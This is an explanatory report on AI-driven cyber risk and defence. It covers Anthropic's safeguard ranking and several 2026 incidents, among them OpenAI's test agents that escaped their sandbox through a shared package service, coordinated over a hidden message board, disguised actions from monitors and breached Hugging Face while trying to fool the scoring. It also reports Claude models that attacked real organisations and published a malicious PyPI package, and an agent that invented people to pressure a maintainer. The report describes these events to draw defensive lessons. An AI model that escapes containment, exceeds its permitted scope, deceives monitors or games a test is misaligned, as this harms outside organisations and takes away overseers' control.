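Anthropic gives four examples of safeguards that lose value: unusual ports, extra network hops, rate limits and text-message codes.

A *port* is a numbered entry point on a computer. Remote logins usually go through port 22, and some administrators move them to a random high number so that casual attackers won't find them. A computer has only 65,535 ports, though, so a program that tries 1,000 a second can try them all in about 66 seconds. Attackers could scan ports this quickly long before AI, but they then had to work out what they had found, which an agent can now do too.

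Extra hops force an intruder to take over several machines in turn to reach anything valuable. This used to deter attackers because each machine took time and skill, but Claude Mythos Preview got through 32 steps on an unmonitored AISI test network. Hops are still useful on a monitored network, since each one gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder.

Rate limits are harder to classify because their value depends on what the attacker has to guess. They are worth having, but they can't make up for a weak password. Suppose a website allows ten guesses an hour on each account and its users have random four-letter passwords. Trying all 456,976 possibilities on one account takes about five years, but an attacker who works on 1,000 accounts at once makes 10,000 guesses an hour and gets into the first one after about 46 hours on average. With random twelve-letter passwords, the same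 attack would take about a billion years.

Text-message codes are a form of *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The code works for anyone who types it in, including an attacker who has intercepted the message or tricked the user into revealing it. Tricking users no longer takes a human attacker's time, because AI can hold many convincing conversations at once.

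### Safeguards that patience doesn't weaken

A *hardware-bound credential* is a secret key that never leaves a physical device, such as a security key or a chip in a laptop. To log a user in, the device signs a fresh message from the website with the key. With modern security keys, the signature also covers the website's address, so a signature that a fake site obtains doesn't work on the real one. An attacker who has copied every password in the company still can't log in without one of its devices. The main weakness is that an attacker who controls an employee's laptop may be able to act through it while the employee is logged in.

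A *short-lived token* expires within minutes or hours and allows only named actions. An attacker who finds an expired one in an old file or log can't use it, however long they keep trying. Anthropic expects permanent keys and shared passwords to be among the first things an attacker finds when a model helps search a company's code. But an AI attacker can do a lot in ten minutes, and an intruder who is still on the machine may be able to request a new token. Tokens therefore also need narrow permissions, so that even a fresh one is of little use.

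The third example is a network path that doesn't exist. If a database can't receive connections from a certain machine, an intruder on that machine can't connect to it directly, however many times they try.

Software enforces all three safeguards, and that software can have vulnerabilities. An attacker can get past the tedious safeguards just by making more attempts, but getting past these three requires a stolen device, a configuration mistake or a new flaw. AI also makes new flaws easier to find, so these barriers are not permanent. Anthropic says it ranked its advice by which safeguards it had seen hold or weaken, but it gives no measurements that outsiders could check.

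### What an intruder can reach from one build server

Many company networks have a guarded boundary, and systems inside it tend to trust each other. In a *zero trust* design, every service checks who is making each request and whether that caller is allowed to make it, as if the request had come from the public internet. Each service proves its identity cryptographically and accepts connections only from callers on a list. Anthropic advises making these checks at the receiving service, which makes sense because an intruder who controls the calling service can switch off any check made there.

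Suppose an intruder takes over a hospital's build server, the machine that turns source code into finished programs. On an old-style network, the server can connect to the patient database. A developer once saved the database password on the server for a test, and the intruder finds it and reads the records. The server can also connect to a forgotten trial copy of the hospital website, which still contains real patient data.

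In the design Anthropic recommends, the database accepts connections only from the services that handle appointments and test results, so it refuses the build server even if the intruder has the right password. The hospital has also replaced the saved password with tokens that last ten minutes and let the server do only two things, fetch one project's code and deliver one finished program. The trial copy is gone because the hospital shuts down systems that nobody uses.

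The intruder can still tamper with the programs the server builds. If the hospital releases an altered results page, that page runs as a service the database trusts and can read the records. The SolarWinds intruders used their access to a build process in a similar way. A signed build record may not help, because the compromised server might sign it. One remedy is to build the same code on a separate server and release the program only if the two builds match.

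The lists of permitted callers also have to be short. Suppose a company runs 50 services. If every service can connect to every other, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible connections, but if each accepts only three callers, there are 150. Suppose also that an intruder can take over one in five of the services within reach. On the open network, the intruder gets about 10 of the other 49. On the restricted network, each captured service leads to an average of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 more, so the intruder gets an average of 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1.5 other services.

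If a better AI model lets the intruder take over half of the services within reach, each capture leads to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 more, and the attack can keep spreading. These numbers are invented, and the connections in a real network aren't random. But a company that restricts connections still has to find and fix flaws in its services.

### What to do before the redesign is finished

Anthropic says a full zero trust design takes several years, and companies may not have that long. In April it expected AI models to find vast numbers of old bugs, and combine them into working exploits, within 24 months. Its later guide, *Zero risk isn't the job*, puts this in "the coming months". *The AI shift in cyber risk*, by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), agrees: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

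Some of the steps are much quicker. A company can put an *access proxy* in front of its internal services without rebuilding them. The proxy checks each user's device and login before passing anything on. The company can also find its most widely shared credential, move it into a managed store and replace it.

Removing systems is often quicker still. Anthropic advises companies to keep a current list of everything they expose to the internet and to shut down old services with no clear owner, which are usually unpatched. A model with access to the code and traffic logs can list unused entry points and explain what would happen if the company removed them. A company can also have an agent attack its network from outside, without credentials, to find systems missing from its list.

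### How official advice compares

The UK's NCSC agrees with much of this. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches as AI uncovers old flaws. In the Risky Business podcast episode *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, he argued that faster patching won't be enough, and that organisations also need to expose fewer systems to the internet and design their networks better.

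Anthropic lists patching first and reducing exposure sixth. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, which passes on NCSC advice in Northern Ireland, lists reducing exposure first, before patching. The NCSC's order seems better for an organisation with few staff, because removing a system also removes the need to patch it. Patching still has to come first for systems that people depend on.

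Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC also wants software makers to adopt memory-safe designs and containment technologies such as CHERI, a processor design that restricts in hardware which memory a program can use. For higher-risk organisations, the NCSC recommends privileged access workstations, which are separate computers that staff use only to manage sensitive systems. This is close to Anthropic's advice that production systems should be reachable only from company devices that can prove their identity.

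*The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, published by New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC, on 23 April 2026, also recommends minimising exposure and removing unused applications and accounts. It recommends multi-factor authentication and dividing networks into separate zones, but doesn't rank the different kinds of either. Anthropic calls such zones only "a backstop". An organisation could follow the New Zealand advice by using text-message codes for authentication, which Anthropic counts among the weakened safeguards.

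### Is this just old advice?

Very little of Anthropic's advice is new. Security engineers had recommended zero trust and criticised text-message codes for years. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that the UK government told businesses in April to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos discusses recent incidents involving AI agents in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* and says that the fundamentals defenders have relied on for three decades still decide the outcome.

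Anthropic concedes that many of its recommendations are already standard security advice, and says its contribution is to rank them. This argument is reasonable where safeguards compete for the same budget. A company that was planning to add more network hops, or to give all its staff text-message codes, should now spend the money on security keys. The argument is weaker for patching and keeping an inventory, which were already near the top of most lists.

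In *Seven Sections of 'React Faster.' Zero Sections of 'Prevent.'*, the developer Bala Paranj argues that every part of Anthropic's advice amounts to reacting faster with AI. This is a fair criticism of the sections on patching, handling vulnerability reports and responding to incidents. But Anthropic also advises defenders to write new code in memory-safe languages, remove unused systems and close network paths, all of which work before anyone has found a flaw. Paranj has a point about the order, since Anthropic puts patching first and the barriers that a patient attacker can't wear down fifth.

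### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the intrusion as part of a programme in which Anthropic rewards researchers for finding vulnerabilities. Cathedral's agents used flaws in business software from Anthropic's suppliers. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws.

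Cathedral says its agents found ways to reach sensitive information in less than 12 hours, including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that some of those messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which included business contact details and some basic user account records. It said they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

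Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its testing, and exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Both companies have an interest in their version of events, since Cathedral sells AI-driven security and Anthropic sells security advice and tools to businesses. Yildirim also notes that one of Cathedral's founders was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

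Anthropic also says the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. This is consistent with the 12 hours, which may cover only the successful route. If both accounts are accurate, the agents gave up on a well-defended target and looked for an easier one, as a tireless attacker would be expected to do.

The agents reached salaries but not model weights, which is consistent with Anthropic's barriers having protected its most valuable assets but doesn't establish that they did. Researchers in a reward programme are supposed to stop once they have demonstrated a problem, and Cathedral says it limited its access. Nobody has said publicly whether its agents tried to get from the business systems to the source code or the weights. A real spy would have tried, and would have had more than a few days to do it.

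Monitoring worked at least in part. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The company cut off access the same day and says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws. But the agents had already reached private information, and the public accounts don't give the time between their entry and the first alert.

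The intrusion exposed a limit of the zero trust design, because a company can't rebuild its suppliers' software. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, regards connected third-party applications as a huge problem for everyone. In April, Anthropic had advised companies to ask their suppliers whether they scan their own code for flaws. A customer can't easily check the answer, but it can decide what each application is allowed to read. A scheduling tool, for example, needs to know when a meeting is but doesn't need the transcript. The customer can also disconnect unused applications and delete old records, so that an intruder who gets in through a supplier's software finds less to take.

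## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: a test environment that did not hold

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. In July 2026 the agents got onto the internet anyway, and a few days later they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to break into another company, whereas Cathedral deliberately aimed its agents at Anthropic three months later.

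OpenAI's technical report of 26 August covers the intrusion and the months before it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents did and how they reasoned. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, and had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

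The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must develop a working exploit for a piece of software and submit a hidden string as proof. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure what these models could do without safeguards, OpenAI had left out the ones it uses on its public models.

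### From May to July

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note in an internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through that service. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using such notes and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. |
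| 5 July | A day after agents had overloaded the service, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
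| 20 July | OpenAI recognised that its own agents were probably responsible. |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected its data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) notes with amusement that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials while dealing with its intruder.

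The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, and they downloaded four private code repositories. A Hugging Face summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

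### A service that every agent could reach

Agents that write and run code need software packages, ready-made pieces of code. OpenAI didn't want them to download packages from the public internet, so it ran an internal service that fetched packages for them. This is sensible in principle, since one service is easier to control than thousands of websites. But the service could itself connect to the internet, and many agents shared it.

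On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then reached it through the package service, which OpenAI had permitted for another purpose. To keep an agent off the internet, a company has to check which services the agent can reach, then what each of those services can reach, and so on. Suppose a hospital gives an agent no internet access but lets it use a document converter that can download files. The agent's *outbound access*, the set of network destinations it can reach, may in practice include everything the converter can reach.

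A safer package service would have no internet connection while agents are using it. A separate process could download and check approved packages, then copy them to a store that agents can read but not change. But agents couldn't install a package that nobody had approved in advance. OpenAI says it had been balancing security against usefulness.

OpenAI had also given many workloads the same credential for the package service. Agents that were supposed to work separately could therefore find what others had written there, and they used the service as a message board. The shared credential already allowed this, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability. Shared credentials also make investigations harder, because log entries don't show which workload used the credential and revoking it cuts off every workload that uses it.

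OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads when it rebuilt the service in early July, but the agents had a new message board within three days. Wijk and colleagues explain that an agent could leave messages with only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that the service wasn't explicitly designed to isolate its users. To prevent this, as well as separate credentials, each workload needed its own copy of the service, or one it could read from without leaving anything behind.

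About 1,200 agents used the second message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. When one agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

### Credentials left in public

The agents got their first Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, when one of them found 14 that users had exposed in a public dataset on the site. All 14 still worked and could be used to upload material. During the attack, the agents also stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, using an exposed credential. OpenAI later found that agents in unrelated training work had used other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

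Users are responsible for passwords they publish by mistake, but a platform can limit the harm by issuing short-lived tokens, scanning public material for anything that looks like a credential, and canceling what it finds. After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens, which helps only those who do so.

Hugging Face also had a shared credential with excessive permissions. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a setup error had given full administrator rights to an account that connected several internal clusters, or groups of servers, so the agents gained control of all those clusters once they had its credential. noze concludes that the defences failed in managing identities rather than in code. This slightly overstates the case, because the agents also needed previously unknown flaws, both to leave OpenAI's environment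 and to get far enough into Hugging Face's to find the credential. But the setup error turned a limited intrusion into a serious one, and a routine review of administrator rights could have found it.

### Warnings that nobody put together

By early July, at least three groups at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem. One team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July knew that someone had taken over the service, but they did not know about the message board or what it meant. They fixed the vulnerability they had found and restarted the tests, which would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary break-in.

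OpenAI gives no reason for the decision of 27 June. The nature of the test may have contributed, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack things, so an alert about an attack looks like a sign that the test is working. A monitor for such a test therefore has to check where the agents are acting. Any activity outside the assigned target should count as an incident, even if the same activity would be normal inside it.

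OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much the company was to blame for not responding earlier. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

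Hugging Face had a similar difficulty over a much shorter time. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, noze reports, but nobody gave them high enough priority for staff to recognize a single intrusion while it was under way. An AI-assisted system eventually linked the signals. Hugging Face cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after they first obtained internal credentials from its servers.

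The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, has since advised security teams to connect activity across agents, identities and systems instead of judging alerts one at a time. A co-author of the alliance's post-mortem, writing for the training organisation SANS, also recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorised in advance to shut it down.

### Tasks that no model had solved

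ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked its records and found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products do, and agents with more time were more likely to join the message board. They rarely gave up, and training had probably encouraged this persistence, since OpenAI found cases where an agent was rewarded on a broken task after probing systems it wasn't supposed to touch. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a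 failure of alignment, meaning the model's own aims and conduct, as of security.

The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI and Hugging Face both say the agents were trying to find solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But the agents assumed the scoring system would also check how they got the answer, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's summary partly supports this account, and adds that its scoring system made no such check. The agents could have handed in their answers days earlier and got the same score.

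If Wijk and colleagues are right, guarding the answers more closely wouldn't have prevented the attack. Dropping the 198 tasks might have, but the test could then no longer show when a model first solves one of them. OpenAI is instead training its models by rewarding them for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

Some agents read the message board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning, and left. A few tried to prevent others from moving private data. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the number was 20,000, 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total, although many of the rest may never have found the message board. Better training would reduce that percentage, but with so many agents, even a very small percentage is enough agents to cause a breach.

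### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI's main lesson for security is that safeguards have to be independent of each other. Suppose an attacker has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails in one attack out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same attack with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million. If all three fail for the same reason, they fail together once in 100 attacks. Over 10,000 attacks, that would mean about 100 breaches, compared with a 1% chance of any breach if the failures are independent.

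Partial dependence is nearly as bad. Suppose only a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared weakness, and the rest are independent. Each safeguard still fails once in 100 attacks, but about one attack in 1,000 now defeats all three, compared with one in a million if all their failures were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate.

In July, the barrier meant to keep OpenAI's agents apart and the barrier meant to keep them off the internet both failed at the same point, the package service. Agents inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring. But monitoring is not fully independent if an intruder can collect its credentials along with those for the systems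 it protects.

The calculation also treats each attack as independent, with the same odds of success, which is wrong for agents that share what they learn. After one agent gets past a safeguard, the others can repeat its method, and the safeguard will fail nearly every time until somebody repairs it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began with emergency measures. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound access for the affected research workloads, and began removing the package service from them. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

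One lasting change is that high-risk or untrusted code now has to run inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel. A *container* is lighter but uses the kernel of the machine it runs on, so a flaw in that kernel can let code out. On 19 July, agents escaped from a container through a recent, publicly known kernel flaw, an example of the patch gap inside an AI company. Virtual machines aren't enough on their own either. On 9 July, two agents had each gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and one of them then reached the internet through the package service.

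OpenAI therefore puts two separate network controls around this work, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. Code that takes over its sandbox may be able to tamper with the sandbox control, but it should still face the cluster control. The second control adds much less if the same administrator's credential can change both, or if both run software with the same flaw. OpenAI describes them as independent, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check.

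OpenAI no longer allows direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work. If a task needs material from the internet, the agent can get it only from a service that stores copies. Other research can use the service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. These exceptions need the most attention because each creates another indirect path to the internet. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

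Even a well-designed environment changes as people work on it, and two separate changes that look harmless can together open a path that neither would alone. OpenAI is building tools that regularly use its own models to attack its research environments and check that the barriers still hold. It wants this testing to become continuous. A stronger model may find a way out that an earlier one missed, so OpenAI would need to repeat the check with each new model before relaxing any restrictions.

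The remaining change is a quick way to stop tests. OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt them across the company by type of work, agent or task. The events of 19 July show the need for one. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. Agents had read the 956 secrets by about 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI now also runs monitors that read the reasoning and actions of agents in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas the 27 June test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule applies Saltzer and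 Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to people's decisions.

Even in an hour, agents can take hundreds of actions. On 11 July, the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face, investigators counted 7,677 actions, an average of 320 an hour. Most of the agents' actions over the whole attack failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, but a few successes were enough. OpenAI is working on a system that stops a test automatically if nobody answers an alert, and wants severe cases eventually to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

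### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the company's first repairs: closing the two paths by which malicious datasets could run code, replacing the affected credentials, and tightening the rules for what may run on its clusters. A serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which matters because most of this intrusion took place over a weekend. noze adds that Hugging Face stopped programs in its clusters from reaching the cloud service that issues credentials to the machines they run on.

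The clean-up went well beyond the machines that the agents had certainly controlled. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered material from the hacking test across its servers, and staff struggled to distinguish it from real malicious code, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists this approach among the measures that worked, along with replacing credentials in bulk. The approach is practical only for a company that can recreate its servers automatically, which it has to set up before an attack.

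Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate, because the commercial models it tried first blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would normally take days. This supports Chismon's point that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves in advance. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

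### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards around its public products would have caught the agents, but some of the claims in its argument are much stronger than others.

OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber work would probably have flagged the ExploitGym activity as unsafe. That doesn't help much, because they would have flagged the assigned tasks too. OpenAI had left the filters off because the test can't measure a model's full ability while they are on.

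Agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software of a public product. OpenAI's technical report calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't name the model tested. OpenAI had locked away the model that drove the attack, so the experiments may have used a different one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left the original prompt out of its report, which makes the comparison harder to judge. If the same reduction had applied to the original incident, about 7 agents would have attacked instead of 700. Those 7 might still have been enough to carry out the attack, because they could share discoveries on a message board.

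In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a second model reviews risky actions. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it was given. A reviewer can miss some actions and still be useful, because one flag can be enough to stop a run. But OpenAI tested it on runs already known to be bad. A fair test would also include ordinary runs, because staff will start to ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

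Wijk and colleagues neither confirm nor contradict these claims. They had agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards or planned remedies, and they didn't see its report before publication. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the three researchers say no important information is missing except where they note it.

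Some of the evidence from Wijk and colleagues favours OpenAI. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task, which a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch fairly easily. But at least 7% of the agent records the researchers examined contained actions that the agents had disguised as something else, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed some cases when the researchers used it to search for such tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors see, and the disguised actions that the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, a reviewing model should get its record of events from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it.

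OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors by studying this incident, so detecting it doesn't show how well they would detect a different one. OpenAI also already had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. An earlier or clearer warning would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test. The rule that requires responders to pause when they are unsure may therefore matter more than the monitors' accuracy.

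Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by the agents of large AI companies, including escapes from tests and invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in the worst cases and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the model that led this attack, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced its behaviour.

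## Anthropic's evaluation incidents: isolation that was stated but not enforced

OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of the six took place in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and began contacting the organisations on 27 July.

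The runs were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber, ran the test environment. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and neither company knew. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had left off the filters that block cyberattacks in its public models.

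In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to study, Anthropic found a batch of runs with internet access that the first review had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

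### Four incidents, four models

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software stopped the exit command from working. The model then mistook an outsider's machine for part of the exercise, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. It never concluded that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, and continued until it had used up its token budget.

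Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with almost the same name. In four runs, it took the real company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it identified the system as real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 treated PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software, as if it were a simulated copy. It published a malicious package there, and 15 outside systems ran it. One of those systems leaked a credential, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model explained away the signs that it was acting on real systems, and it was preparing another package when its session ran out of time.

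An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one company's system. It was the only one of the four to stop because it recognised that a target was real. This may have been luck, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of Anthropic's replays from that point.

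### Weak passwords and no alarms

None of the three incidents reported in July required a sophisticated attack. Anthropic says the models got in through basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that didn't require a login. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

Being small gives a company little protection against an attacker that scans widely. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a company it had not singled out. If one system in 1,000 has a weakness this basic, and such systems are scattered at random, a search of 9,000 systems will find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999^9000, or about 99.99%.

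Software makers can prevent much of this by shipping products that refuse to run with a weak password or without a login. Hardware-bound credentials are stronger than any password, but they don't help if a forgotten service requires no login. Companies also need alerts for unusual use of their data. In one run, Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all the real company's users and deleted an account. An alert on bulk downloads might have caught the download.

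Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malicious code. Only one of the systems leaked a credential that the model could use. A sandbox for untrusted code shouldn't contain credentials for a live database, because some of the code it runs will be hostile. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour.

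### A sentence in a prompt doesn't close a connection

Telling an agent that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it. In these tests, the false statement may have done harm by giving the models a reason to regard real websites as convincing fakes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies even if a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

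The original prompts also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic's later experiments cast doubt on its July view that stating this clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
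|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so a rule at the top of the prompt would soon have been far back in the context. These replays started when the model was already close to a harmful action, and a rule given at the start of the run might have kept it from getting that close. But companies should not rely on an instruction that can lose half its effect within a few turns.

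The network therefore has to enforce the limit, and someone has to test it before each run, including indirect paths like the one through OpenAI's package service. The research model reached the internet through the machines it had been told to attack, so a tester who tried to open a website from the model's own machine might have found nothing wrong.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to attack a test copy of its website. The prompt names the copy as the only permitted target, and the network blocks everything else. Before every run, a script tests the block by trying to reach an outside address and the real patient database from the agent's machine and from every machine the agent might take over. If any attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start.

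The agent should also be able to end a task it can't complete. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end its exercise eight times. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

Checks like these matter most when two organisations share the work, because each can assume that the other has closed the network. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during an Irregular test, again because the site shared its name with a fictional company. A source told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on how to run tests with internet access.

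### The AI Security Institute's open connection

The UK's AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

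In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being watchful.

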